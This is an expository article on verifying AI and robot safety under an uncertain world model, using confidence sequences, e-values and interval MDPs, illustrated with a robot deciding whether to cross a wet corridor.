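# Confidence sequences as shrinking sets of plausible world models

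## Three ways to verify safety when the world model is uncertain

Shrinking-set verification is a method for proving that a robot or other AI system acts safely in an environment its designers only partly know. The designers start with many candidate descriptions of the environment. A statistical test discards the candidates that fit the data badly, and a verification program repeats the safety proof for the rest. The method combines older work on confidence sequences in statistics and on verifying uncertain models in computer science.

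Shrinking-set verification has two simpler alternatives. Engineers can prove safety for a single world model and add an alarm that goes off if the data contradict it, or they can prove safety for a fixed set of models chosen in advance. The single-model proof takes little work and leaves the system free to do a lot, but it guarantees very little if the model is wrong. The fixed-set proof accounts for uncertainty about the model, but as a result it tends to forbid safe actions. Shrinking-set verification seems to account for the same uncertainty while becoming, after enough data, almost as easy and permissive as the single-model proof. The discussion below examines how far this is true.

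### Models, policies and safety properties

A world model describes how the environment responds to actions, usually as probabilities of what happens next. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combines it with a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification *relative to the world model*. If the world model is wrong, even a flawless proof does not guarantee that the real system meets the specification.

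The usual formal world model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for every state s and action a, the probabilities P(s, a, s′) of landing in each next state s′. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in the simplest case one action per state. Once the policy is fixed, chance is the only source of uncertainty, and a program can compute how likely the system is to end up in any given state.

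*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) represents a safety property as a set of safe states, and a run is safe if every state it visits is in the set. Designers can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero, so they choose a risk limit ε, the largest probability of a violation they will accept.

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer et al., 2026) uses coins to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a player chooses one of several coins to toss and wins on heads. A player who knows each coin's bias can easily choose the best one but may still lose, because the toss is random. This chance within the model is aleatory uncertainty. A player who doesn't know the biases can't be sure which coin to choose. This ignorance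 about which model is true is epistemic uncertainty, and it is the only kind that data can reduce. After 400 heads in 1,000 tosses, a coin's bias probably lies between 0.3 and 0.5, but the next toss is still random.

### A robot and a wet corridor

A delivery robot has to get from one end of a building to the other. The short route goes through a corridor with a wet floor, where the robot slips with unknown probability θ on each crossing, independently of earlier crossings. A dry detour is safe but slow. The operators allow the robot to use the corridor only if θ is at most ε = 0.05.

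The MDP for this example has three states: near end, far end and fallen. The first two are safe. From the near end, the action "cross" leads to "fallen" with probability θ and to the far end with probability 1 − θ, while "detour" always leads to the far end. Since θ is the only unknown, each value of θ between 0 and 1 defines one world model.

The limit applies to each crossing separately, so a robot with θ exactly at 0.05 that crosses a hundred times will slip at least once with probability 0.994. The only way to learn about θ is to cross. When the robot may not cross on its own, technicians can still collect data by running supervised trials with the robot on a safety line.

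### The single-model proof with an alarm

Suppose the engineers estimate θ at 0.02 from earlier trials. Verification is then just checking that 0.02 is below 0.05, so the robot may cross. While the robot works, a test compares its record of slips with the model θ = 0.02. If the test rejects the model, the robot switches to the detour.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) states the basic requirement on such an alarm. If the model is true, the probability that the alarm *ever* goes off, however long the run, must be at most an error level α. With α = 0.01 in the corridor, an operator whose model is right gets an easy proof and free use of the corridor, with at most a 1% chance of losing that use to a false alarm.

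The requirement on false alarms gives no protection if the model is wrong. Suppose θ is really 0.08. Even the best test of 0.02 against 0.08, which requires guessing 0.08 in advance, would need close to a hundred crossings on average to raise the alarm, and the robot would slip on seven or eight of them. Each of those crossings would have a valid safety proof, but the proof would assume that θ is 0.02.

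The opposite failure is less dangerous but perhaps more annoying. If the true θ is 0.03, crossing is acceptable, but the model θ = 0.02 is false, and a good test will eventually reject it. The robot then stops using the corridor for no safety reason. This is close to the normal case for models learned from data. Kurečka and colleagues point out that a single learned model almost never matches the environment exactly, so an alarm is almost certain to be warranted and gives the operator little information. They therefore build alarms for whole sets of models as well as single ones.

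The engineers could keep the single proof and discount it by the chance that the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if this chance is at most 1% at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for 100 steps should meet it in reality with probability at least 0.99 to the power 100, or about 0.37. That guarantee is weak, and someone still has to justify the 1% bound.

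### Fixed-set verification

Here the engineers treat θ as unknown. Suppose their earlier trials support any value from 0.01 to 0.12. They verify safety against every value in that range by checking the worst-case risk, which is the highest probability of a violation under any model in the set. This risk is 0.12, above 0.05, so the robot must take the detour.

Real systems have many unknown probabilities, and the standard tool for them is the interval MDP, in which each transition probability is known only to lie in an interval. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) describe the worst-case computation as a game in their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*: the agent picks actions, and an imagined opponent called "nature" picks the least favourable probabilities that the set allows. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, builds an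 interval MDP once from a fixed batch of data, so that the intervals contain all the true probabilities with a stated confidence. It then uses the worst case to compute a shield, which blocks actions not certified as safe.

As long as the true model is in the set, whatever the verifier certifies is within the risk limit, and this guarantee doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem in time. But the method is less permissive, because it can block actions that are within the limit. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose probability of reaching an unsafe state is between 10% and 30%, with a limit of 20%. A worst-case shield blocks it, although the true probability may well be 12%. In the corridor, the robot would take the detour forever even if θ were 0.02, because the design has no way to change the verdict after a thousand good trial crossings.

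### Shrinking-set verification

The obvious repair is to let them change it. The design runs as a loop:

1. Choose a class of models wide enough to contain the true one, and an error level α. For the corridor this can be every θ from 0 to 1.
2. Observe what happens after each action.
3. Remove the models that the data reject, using a test that stays valid however often anyone looks at the results. A removed model never returns. The models that remain form the plausible set.
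4. Recompute the worst-case risk over the plausible set.
5. Permit only those actions whose worst-case risk is at most ε.
6. Where no such action exists, use a fallback. Then go back to step 2.

At first the plausible set for the corridor includes values near 1, so the robot detours while technicians run trials. After a while the set's upper end might fall to 0.09, which is still too high. Once it drops below 0.05, the robot may cross, and the data then come from its ordinary work.

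The test in step 3 cannot be an ordinary confidence interval. Such an interval is valid at one sample size that the analyst fixes beforehand, and, as Bongers explains in a short article on learning agents, the guarantee breaks as soon as someone looks at the result and decides on that basis whether to collect more. The loop does exactly this at every turn. It needs a confidence sequence, a sequence of sets C₁, C₂, … for which

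P(the true θ lies in Cₜ for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Ramdas (2018), in the lecture notes *Confidence sequences*, proves that this is equivalent to a guarantee at whatever moment an observer chooses to stop.

The event inside the parentheses is coverage. When coverage holds, the true model is among those the verifier checked, so the true risk of a permitted crossing is at most the worst-case risk, which is at most ε. Here ε limits the harm from chance within the true model, while α limits the probability that the verifier ever errs because it doesn't know the true model. Fixed-set verification has the same two-part structure. In the single-model proof, α is instead the probability of stopping a good robot, and it doesn't limit how long a bad one keeps going.

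Keeping the intervals valid at all times makes them wider. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) stay within a factor of two of the usual fixed-sample width over five orders of magnitude in time. The verifier also has to run repeatedly, which takes a lot of computation for a large MDP but very little for the corridor.

The bigger drawback in the corridor is the amount of data needed. If θ is 0.02, even a test tuned in advance to that value needs about 380 crossings on average to rule out everything above 0.05 at α = 0.01. If θ is 0.04, a test tuned to 0.04 needs about 4,100. If θ is exactly 0.05, the operators' own rule allows crossing, but the loop will probably never certify it. So the loop gets "close to the freedom of a single-model proof" only eventually, and how soon depends on the gap between the true risk and the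 limit.

Without the supervised trials in step 5, the robot would never cross, so it would never collect the data that could permit crossing. Brorholt and colleagues, who recompute a shield as an agent learns, say the central difficulty is that an overly cautious shield can stop exploration altogether. One of their remedies is an optimistic shield, which relies on the lower end of the interval (the 10% in their example) and lets the agent try the action. The agent can then collect data, but this gives up the worst-case guarantee that was the reason for keeping a set of models.

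### Where the parts come from

None of the parts is new. Howard and colleagues trace confidence sequences back at least to Darling and Robbins, whose 1967 paper constructed them for means, variances and medians. Paulson (1969), in *Sequential Interval Estimation for the Means of Normal Populations*, traced them further back, to Abraham Wald's founding work on sequential analysis, and credited Darling and Robbins with new types.

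The interval MDP goes back to *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997), which defines a set of ordinary MDPs by upper and lower bounds on probabilities and rewards, and gives an algorithm that bounds a policy's value across the whole set. The journal version (2000) describes these sets as an efficiently solvable special case of MDPs with imprecise parameters. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) extended the work from rewards to the probability of reaching given states, which is the form that most safety properties take.

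Dalrymple and colleagues introduced the division into world model, specification and verifier, at least as a general programme for AI. Their definition covers all three designs, since it allows a single world model, a set of them or a distribution over them. They also want the world model, or its relevant parts, to be monitored at run time. In their self-driving example, monitors serve as an alarm by checking whether the model's assumptions still hold, and the car takes a backup action if they do not.

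*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes an earlier form of this loop. It begins with a finite set of models, each with its own differential equations, control program and formal safety proof. The system takes only actions that are safe under all the surviving models, and a monitor removes any model that the observed motion contradicts. One variant favours actions that help to eliminate models. Their definition requires every state to have at least one action that is acceptable under all the surviving models, as the detour is in the corridor. In their setting a single observation can rule out a model, whereas a slip in the corridor rules out only θ = 0 and makes every other value more or less likely. The probabilistic version therefore needs confidence sequences.

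### What counts as evidence

Most of the strong claims about these designs are theorems, so they apply only where their assumptions hold. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a shield computed on a learned set of models is sound for the unknown MDP. Its experiments assume that the engineers know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every transition that exists. The proof does not show whether a given building or road meets either condition.

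Benchmarks measure how many samples a verification method needs. Kueffner and colleagues report that their tool needs on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art, which matters a great deal if each sample is a supervised trial. But their algorithm deliberately explores unsafe states, because its task is to estimate a probability accurately, so the result doesn't show how a robot would fare if it had to stay safe while collecting those samples. Testing that requires simulations of agents that act and learn at the same time. Brorholt and colleagues run such simulations and examine both safety during training and the quality of the final policy. Their simulated environments are static, with known states and possible transitions, so the agents never face a world outside their model class.

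Kueffner and colleagues construct a small MDP with one unknown probability as a counterexample. They show that a procedure which keeps recomputing ordinary confidence intervals can stop when the interval is certain to exclude the true value. One such case is enough to invalidate a general proof, and by their account it invalidates the correctness arguments of most earlier work on the problem. It does not measure how often the failure would occur in practice.

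## Proofs about which models the data can rule out

Suppose the technicians who supervise the robot's trial crossings use an ordinary 95% upper limit on θ, the probability of a slip. With no slips, this limit drops below 0.05 after 59 crossings, because a robot with θ = 0.05 gets through 59 crossings without slipping only 4.8% of the time. If the robot slips once in those 59, the technicians carry on because they don't want to throw the data away. With one slip, the limit drops below 0.05 after 93 crossings in total, and with two slips, after 124.

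Each of these numbers is right for technicians who chose that sample size in advance. Technicians who check at 59, 93 and 124, and open the corridor the first time the limit looks good, have a higher error rate. If θ is just above 0.05, the probability that they have wrongly opened the corridor is 4.8% after the first check, 7.5% after the second and 9.3% after the third. More checks raise this probability further, and with enough of them it gets arbitrarily close to 100%.

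### Why recomputed intervals fail

Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, describe the same habit in a psychology laboratory, where a scientist tests a hypothesis after every few subjects and stops once the result is significant at the 5% level. With common tests such as the t-test, a scientist willing to keep adding subjects indefinitely will reject a true hypothesis with probability 1.

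Kueffner and colleagues found this error in statistical model checking, the branch of verification that estimates probabilities in an MDP from sampled runs. The usual algorithm samples some transitions, computes confidence intervals for their probabilities, and then computes an interval for the probability of reaching a goal. If that last interval is wider than a target, the algorithm gathers more data and starts again. In six earlier works that they cite, the algorithm uses the whole error level α in every round.

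The counterexample mentioned earlier has four states: a start, a middle, a goal and a dead end. From the start, the only action leads to the middle with unknown probability p and otherwise to the dead end. From the middle, the only action always leads to the goal, so the probability of reaching the goal from the start is p.

If p = 1/2 and each arrival in the middle counts as +1 and each dead end as −1, the total after n runs is usually of the order of √n. But by the law of the iterated logarithm, the total reaches a size of about √(2n log log n) infinitely often, with probability 1. This corresponds to an error of about √(log log n / 2n) in the estimate of p. The half-width of Hoeffding's interval, a standard choice, is √(log(2/α) / 2n). Because log log n grows without limit while log(2/α) stays fixed, the error exceeds the half-width at some sample size. The probability that the interval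 contains the true p at *every* sample size is therefore 0, when it should be 1 − α. Kueffner and colleagues prove this, for small enough α, for every interval that contains the observed frequency and shrinks at the usual rate of √(1/n).

This alone doesn't show that the simplest algorithm fails. The width of Hoeffding's interval depends only on n, so an algorithm that stops when one such interval is narrow enough does so at a sample size that can be calculated in advance, and the ordinary guarantee holds. The guarantee can fail when the algorithm combines several intervals. Suppose it samples the first transition heavily and the second hardly at all. Its interval for the first is [L, U] and its interval for the second is still [0, 1], so the interval for the product is [0, U]. If the target width equals p, the algorithm stops when U falls below p, which is exactly when the interval excludes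 the true answer. By the law of the iterated logarithm, this happens with probability 1.

The example is contrived, and an event with probability 1 can still take a very long time to occur. For α = 0.05, log log n overtakes log(2/α) only at about 2 × 10¹⁷ runs. Kueffner and colleagues report that they could not find a case where the existing programs based on Hoeffding's bound fail reliably, because that bound is so conservative. Exact binomial intervals, which the technicians used above, are much less conservative. Kueffner and colleagues cite earlier work showing that repeated use of one standard exact interval, the Clopper–Pearson interval, breaks its guarantee for certain settings. The existing programs may therefore have avoided failure because their bounds use data inefficiently. That is a poor basis for a safety case, since anyone who makes the interval more efficient also removes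 the accidental protection.

### Betting against a model

The repair needs a measure of evidence that stays valid under constant checking. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains such a measure as a bet. A gambler who doubts the model θ = q starts with one unit of money and bets on each crossing, at odds set by the model. If the model is true, the odds are fair and no strategy has a positive expected profit. If the model is false, a gambler who predicts slips better than the model can get rich. The gambler's wealth therefore measures the evidence against the model.

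Suppose a gambler thinks a slip is as likely as not, while the model θ = 0.05 gives it a probability of 0.05. A suitable ticket for the first crossing costs 1 and pays 10 after a slip or 0.526 after a clean crossing. Each payoff is the gambler's probability for the outcome divided by the model's: 0.5/0.05 and 0.5/0.95. The bet is fair under the model because the expected payoff, 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.526, is 1, the same as the ticket's price. The payoffs are likelihood ratios, and for a single model every fair bet has this form.

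An e-value is the payoff of such a ticket. Formally, it is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. If the gambler reinvests everything at each crossing, the payoffs multiply, and the running wealth is an e-process. Its expected value under the hypothesis is at most 1 at every stopping time, meaning under any stopping rule that uses only the data so far. For a hypothesis that covers many models, such as "θ is at least 0.05", one can run a separate bet against each model and report the smallest wealth.

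Ville's inequality, from 1939, turns wealth into an error probability. If E₁, E₂, … is an e-process for a true hypothesis, then

P(Eₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

To prove this for a gambler's wealth, suppose the gambler quits the moment it reaches 1/α. Quitting is another strategy, so the expected wealth after any number n of crossings is still at most 1. Wealth is never negative, and a gambler who has quit holds at least 1/α, so the expected wealth is at least 1/α times the probability of having quit by crossing n. That probability is therefore at most α. This holds for every n, so the probability of ever reaching 1/α is also at most α.

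Ville called the result the theorem of gamblers' ruin. A gambler who starts with 1 unit, plays at fair odds and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 units. The rule against debt is essential because a gambler with unlimited credit could be sure of winning by doubling the stake after every loss.

The inequality is usually loose. Wealth moves in jumps, so it tends to overshoot 1/α, and as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) stresses, the actual rate of false rejections can be well below α. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) tightens the inequality somewhat by adding a random draw, but only at the final stopping time. A robot that keeps working has no final stopping time, so this doesn't help the loop much.

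### The plausible set and its coverage

To build the plausible set, run one such bet against every candidate model at once, all on the same crossings, and keep the models whose gamblers have never reached 1/α:

Cₜ = {θ : Eₛ(θ) < 1/α for every s ≤ t}.

Statisticians call this test inversion, because it turns a family of tests into a set of estimates. The true model θ* leaves the set only if the wealth of the gambler betting against it reaches 1/α at some time. Because θ* is true, this happens with probability at most α, by Ville's inequality. Hence θ* stays in Cₜ for all t with probability at least 1 − α, which is the coverage guarantee.

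The proof works without splitting α among the models, even if the set starts with infinitely many, because removing a false model is never a mistake. The other gamblers are all betting against false models, so it doesn't matter if some of them get rich by luck.

The condition "for every s ≤ t" makes the set a running intersection, so a removed model never returns. This matters because the evidence against a model can fall as well as rise. Suppose a test at α = 0.05 has just excluded θ = 0.05 after 158 clean crossings, with a wealth of 20.8, and the robot slips on the next crossing. With the bet worked out in the next part, the wealth drops to 2.6. A set based only on current wealth would include θ = 0.05 again, its upper end would rise to about 0.064, and the robot could no longer use the corridor. The running intersection keeps θ = 0.05 excluded, so the robot can still use the corridor.

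The guarantee already allows for this, even though it can look like ignoring bad news. When coverage holds, the true model is in every set so far, so it is also in their intersection. Taking the intersection therefore does not increase the error probability. But if bad luck removes the true model, no later data can bring it back, whereas a set that used only the current wealth might include it again. The argument also needs θ to stay the same. If someone waxes the floor after crossing 158, the new slip is evidence about a different θ.

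### The corridor with a uniform mixture

How should the gambler bet without knowing θ? One answer is to divide the first unit of money evenly over all the values between 0 and 1 and let each part bet on its own value. Statisticians call this the method of mixtures. After t crossings with k slips, the total wealth of the gambler betting against θ = q is

Eₜ(q) = B(k+1, t−k+1) / (q^k (1−q)^(t−k)).

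The denominator is the probability of the record under q. The numerator is the record's probability under θ, averaged over all values of θ. B is the beta function, and for whole numbers k and t, B(k+1, t−k+1) = k!(t−k)!/(t+1)!. The gambler's bets are equivalent to giving a slip on the next crossing a probability of (k+1)/(t+2) after seeing k slips in t crossings. This is 1/2 before the first crossing, as in the ticket above.

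With no slips, the formula reduces to 1/((t+1)(1−q)^t). With q = 0.05 and α = 0.05, the gambler needs a wealth of 20. The wealth first falls, reaching 0.13 after 18 clean crossings, because most of the money was on values of θ far above 0.05. It is back above 1 after 88 crossings, and it reaches 19.9 after 157 and 20.8 after 158. A clean record is even less likely under larger values of q, so at crossing 158 the test has excluded every value from 0.05 upwards.

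Excluding θ = 0.05 takes 158 crossings if the robot never slips, 210 if it slips once, and 254 if it slips twice. A robot with θ = 0.02 has a 4% chance of making 158 crossings in a row without a slip, so it will usually need more. At an observed slip rate of exactly 2%, 12 slips in 600 crossings are enough to exclude 0.05, but 11 in 550 are not.

The test with a fixed sample size needed 59 clean crossings. Little of the difference of 99 crossings comes from looking at the data all the time, because an anytime-valid bet can be just as fast. If a gambler puts everything on θ = 0, the wealth against θ = 0.05 after t clean crossings is 1/0.95^t, which reaches 20 at crossing 59. This bet is equivalent to the fixed-sample test, since both reject after 59 clean crossings and not otherwise. However, the first slip reduces the gambler's wealth to zero, leaving nothing to bet with. Ramdas and colleagues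 call this "betting the farm".

The extra crossings therefore make it possible to continue after a slip, and they also guard against slip rates that don't matter here. The uniform gambler put 95% of the money on values above 0.05, where it couldn't help prove that θ is below 0.05. A gambler who bets against each q by spreading the money evenly over the values below it needs 88 clean crossings and can still continue after a slip. The Beta(½, ½) mixture, which covers the whole range but favours extreme values, needs 116. Kueffner and colleagues kept the uniform mixture in their experiments to avoid fitting the method to their benchmarks, but suggest that domain knowledge could improve on it. Coverage holds for any mixture the engineers pick before seeing the data.

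The comparison also favours the fixed-sample test because it covers only perfect records. A robot with θ = 0.02 passes the 59-crossing test 30% of the time, and when it fails, the technicians have no valid way to continue. In other problems, sequential testing clearly needs fewer observations on average. Ramdas and Wang consider telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. The best test with a fixed sample size needs 280 tosses. Wald's sequential test, which may stop early in favour of either answer, needs about 139 on average, whichever of the two coins is tossed.

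In the long run, the speed depends on how different the models are. If the gambler knew θ, the logarithm of the wealth would grow on average by

D = θ log(θ/q) + (1−θ) log((1−θ)/(1−q))

per crossing, and no other bet has a higher growth rate. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, prove under mild conditions that the expected time to reach 1/α is log(1/α)/D plus a smaller term. For θ = 0.02 and q = 0.05, D is 0.0121. That gives the 380 crossings quoted earlier for α = 0.01, and about 250 for α = 0.05. The uniform gambler needed more like 600 because of having to learn θ along the way. At θ = 0.05 exactly, D is zero and the wealth has no tendency to grow at all.

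### Bets that fail

The gambler can revise the bet after each crossing, but must settle it before seeing the next outcome. Ville's inequality no longer applies if the gambler instead compares each model with whichever value of θ best fits the record in hindsight. After one crossing, the best fit gives the observed outcome a probability of 1, whatever the outcome was. For the model θ = 0.05, the payoff is then 1/0.05 after a slip and 1/0.95 after a clean crossing. Its expected value under that model is 2, above the limit of 1 that Ville's inequality requires. Polson and colleagues show more generally that predictions optimised for the whole record don't usually give an e-process, while predictions made one step at a time do.

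Using the best fit to the *earlier* crossings is valid, and it is Kueffner and colleagues' first example of a test for a single transition. But it has the weakness of the all-in bet. If the first crossing is clean, the observed slip rate is 0, so each gambler bets everything on no slip. The first slip then bankrupts the gamblers against every value between 0 and 1, and the plausible set never shrinks again. Ramdas and colleagues warn against this choice for discrete data and recommend smoothing the estimate slightly. Replacing k/t with (k+1)/(t+2) is enough, and it recovers the uniform mixture. Coverage holds with or without the smoothing.

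### Other ways to stay valid at all times

The oldest alternative keeps ordinary intervals and splits α among the looks. If look i gets a share αᵢ and the shares add up to at most α, the union bound guarantees that the probability of an error at one or more looks is at most α. A common choice is αᵢ = 6α/(π²i²), which adds up to α over infinitely many looks. With this choice and a look after every crossing, the robot in the corridor needs 290 clean crossings.

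The shares of α must not shrink too fast. If each look gets half the share of the one before, and the technicians look after every crossing, then clearing the corridor requires 0.95^t ≤ 0.05/2^t, or 1.9^t ≤ 0.05, which never happens. Kueffner and colleagues prove more generally that with halving shares and evenly spaced looks, the maximum width of the intervals never goes to zero. They credit one earlier method, by Ashok and colleagues, with splitting α correctly. That method also halves the shares, but it avoids the problem by looking at exponentially growing intervals of time, although its original code had a bug in this part.

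Spacing out the looks uses less error probability but can delay a conclusion until the next look. If the robot looks after crossings 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with the same 6/(π²i²) shares, 128 clean crossings are not quite enough and it has to wait until crossing 256.

Stitching, which Howard and colleagues developed, removes the gaps. It divides time into stretches that grow geometrically, gives each stretch a share of α, and uses Ville's inequality to cover every moment within a stretch. Unlike a union bound over individual looks, stitching takes advantage of the fact that neighbouring looks share nearly all their data.

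Kueffner and colleagues also take two betting sequences from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. The first, based on Hoeffding's bound, sets the size of each bet from α and the number of crossings alone. The second, based on Bernstein's bound, also uses the variance observed so far. Both have closed forms, so they are quick to compute. The trade-off is that the bets are on slightly unfavourable terms, so the wealth tends to shrink a little even when the model is true.

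The table compares these methods in the corridor at α = 0.05. The fixed-sample and union-bound rows use one-sided limits, which favours them slightly.

| Construction | When it is valid | Order of the width | Clean crossings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exact limit | at one sample size fixed in advance | √(1/t) | 59 |
| Union bound, look after every crossing | always | √(log t / t) | 290 |
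| Union bound, looks at 1, 2, 4, 8, … | at those looks | √(log log t / t) | 256 |
| Stitching, Hoeffding version | always | √(log log t / t) | over 700 |
| Betting with observed variance | always | roughly √(log t / t) | 150 |
| Uniform mixture | always | √(log t / t) | 158 |

In general, the width of a method that is valid at all times cannot shrink faster than √(log log t / t), because the estimate does stray that far by the law of the iterated logarithm. The uniform mixture is a little worse in the long run. Its width contains the term ½ log t, while the union bound with a look after every crossing contains 2 log t, so their widths have the same order but quite different sizes.

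The order of the width is a poor guide for a safety decision that depends on a few hundred trials. The order eventually matters, since log t is about 14 and log log t about 2.6 after a million crossings, but the worst entry in the table has the best possible order. Hoeffding's bound allows for as much variance in rare slips as in fair coin tosses, and even at a single fixed sample size the usual two-sided version needs 738 clean crossings. Safety violations are supposed to be rare, so a method that ignores the observed variance suits them poorly.

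### From one probability to many

A real MDP has many state-action pairs, each with its own unknown probabilities. Kueffner and colleagues divide α among the pairs and run a confidence sequence for each. The data at one pair are independent draws from a fixed distribution, regardless of how the agent decides when to visit it, so the gambler for that pair bets only when the agent visits it.

Dividing α among many corridors only moderately increases the number of crossings needed in each, because that number depends on α only through its logarithm. If a building has a thousand corridors and each gets an error level of 0.05/1000, the uniform mixture needs 305 clean crossings per corridor instead of 158. But each corridor needs its own crossings, so the total number of trials grows with the number of corridors.

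A pair may also have several possible next states, and treating each one's probability separately splits α again. Kueffner and colleagues avoid this with a single bet against the whole distribution over next states. The resulting set has no simple formula, but the verifier only needs the smallest and largest expected values over the set, and the paper proves that a one-dimensional search finds both. On their benchmarks, this test usually needed the fewest samples.

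### Sequential likelihood mixing

Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, extend the method to any family of models that assigns probabilities to observations. Let x be the situation before an observation, such as a state and an action, and let y be what happens next. Each parameter θ, which may now be a long list of numbers, gives a probability or density p(y | x, θ). Before each observation the learner picks a mixing distribution over the parameters, using any method and all the data so far. The average prediction under this distribution is the gambler's bet. A model stays in the set as long as

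−log(probability of the data under θ) ≤ log(1/α) − (sum of the logarithms of the learner's predictions).

The test rejects θ once the learner has assigned the data 1/α times as much probability as θ did. The corridor calculation is the special case with one parameter and two outcomes.

If the learner updates the mixing distribution by Bayes' rule, the condition takes a simple form: keep θ as long as its posterior density is at least α times its prior density. This makes any Bayesian model usable, but the result is not the set that a Bayesian would normally report. In the corridor with a uniform prior, a Bayesian is 95% sure that θ is below 0.05 after only 58 clean crossings. That figure is an average over the prior, and it is correct for robots whose slip rates really do come evenly from the range 0 to 1. The confidence sequence makes no such assumption and holds for every θ separately, which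 is why it takes 158. (Using posterior probabilities to select theories directly is a different design, with its own theorem.)

For a finite set of models, Kirschner and colleagues give an even simpler rule, which compares each model with the best-fitting one in hindsight and adds the logarithm of the number of models to the threshold. With 1,000 models and α = 0.05, the rule removes a model once the data are 20,000 times less likely under it than under the best-fitting one. The sequential version is never worse and may be tighter.

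The theorem requires realizability, which means that some θ in the family must give the true probabilities. In the basic version, these probabilities must also depend only on the present x, so the environment may not drift, although Kirschner and colleagues note that models can condition on the full history instead. The theorem does not restrict how the situations x arise, so the guarantee still holds when an agent chooses its actions based on everything it has seen, as the robot does.

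The learner must also be able to evaluate p(y | x, θ). This is easy for an MDP and for linear dynamics with Gaussian noise, where the plausible set is close to an ellipsoid around the usual estimate. A simulator that generates realistic outcomes but can't compute their probabilities doesn't meet this requirement without modification.

Finally, the learner usually cannot compute the exact Bayesian average of the predictions for complex models, but approximations preserve coverage. A finite sample of parameters is itself a valid mixing distribution, so a crude sample only makes the set larger. Variational inference, a standard technique, replaces the average with a computable lower bound. Because this bound can understate the learner's success, it can make models harder to reject but never easier. The resulting set is therefore at least as large as the one from the exact average.

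Another approach sets a threshold relative to the best fit using known results about how well an online learning algorithm must predict, without running the algorithm. For logistic regression with d parameters, the extra term in the threshold is 10d log(e + St/2d), where S bounds the size of the parameters. This term grows almost in proportion to d, so with many parameters, such worst-case terms can keep nearly every model in the set for a long time.

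Even when the exact calculation is possible, one bet against the whole model is not always better than many separate bets. For two corridors with 158 clean crossings each and α = 0.05 overall, separate tests at 0.025 each give an upper limit of 0.054 for either corridor. A single bet against each pair of values (θ₁, θ₂), with a uniform mixture for each corridor, allows θ₁ to be as high as 0.080 when θ₂ is close to 0, but rules out both being above 0.041. The joint set is better for a robot that must use both corridors on every trip, and worse for one that uses only the first. It is also not rectangular, since the largest plausible value in one corridor depends on the value in the other, and the standard algorithms for interval MDPs can't use that dependence.

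## Proofs that turn a set of models into a safety guarantee

A plausible set narrows down what the environment is like, but operators want to know what will happen to the robot. Write V(π, θ) for the probability that a robot following policy π from its present state ever enters an unsafe state, if θ is the true model. The verifier computes the worst-case risk over the plausible set,

Wₜ(π) = the largest value of V(π, θ) among the models θ in Cₜ.

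When the true model θ* is in Cₜ, the true risk V(π, θ*) is at most Wₜ(π), because Wₜ(π) is the worst-case risk over all models in Cₜ. If coverage holds, θ* is in Cₜ at every time t, so this bound holds for all times t and all policies π at once.

### Choosing the policy from the same data

The bound has to hold for every policy at once because engineers normally use the same data to choose a policy and to verify it. Suppose a building has 100 wet corridors, all with θ = 0.06, and the engineers test each one separately at an error level of 0.05. If the records are independent and each test errs with probability exactly 0.05, at least one corridor passes with probability 1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994, and an engineer looking for a usable corridor will pick one that passed. With a plausible set that covers all 100 corridors jointly, the probability of picking a bad corridor is at most 0.05, however the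 engineer chooses.

There are far more policies than corridors. An MDP with 20 states and 4 actions has 4^20 policies, about a trillion, even counting only those that assign a single action to each state. A proof that gave each policy its own statistical test would have to divide α among all of them. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, avoid this for a demanding safety property, which requires the total cost of a run to stay below a budget with high probability. They treat the remaining budget as part of the state and compute the violation probability backwards from the end of the run, using the worst transition probabilities in a confidence set at each step. The same confidence sets work for every policy, including one the learner picks after seeing the data.

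Lu and Yi also show that finding a policy that meets the limit, and performs almost as well as the best policy with a safety margin of ρ, takes a number of samples that grows as 1/ρ². Halving the margin therefore quadruples the data needed, and they prove that no learner can avoid this growth. Their learner fixes its sample size in advance, so the guarantee is not anytime-valid, but the step from coverage to safety is the same.

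### The α + ε bound

Now let the loop run until some moment τ that depends on the data, such as the first time a useful policy has a worst-case risk of at most ε. The robot adopts that policy and keeps it. Then

P(violation after τ) ≤ α + ε.

The proof has two cases. With probability at most α, θ* is missing from the plausible set at time τ. If θ* is in the set, then given the history up to τ, the rest of the run violates safety with probability V(π, θ*), which is at most ε. Adding α and ε gives the bound. A slightly more careful calculation gives α + (1 − α)ε, which is 0.0975 if α and ε are both 0.05.

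The second case uses only coverage up to τ. It can't also assume coverage at all later times, because later slips help determine whether θ* stays in the set, and conditioning on it staying there would change the probability of a slip.

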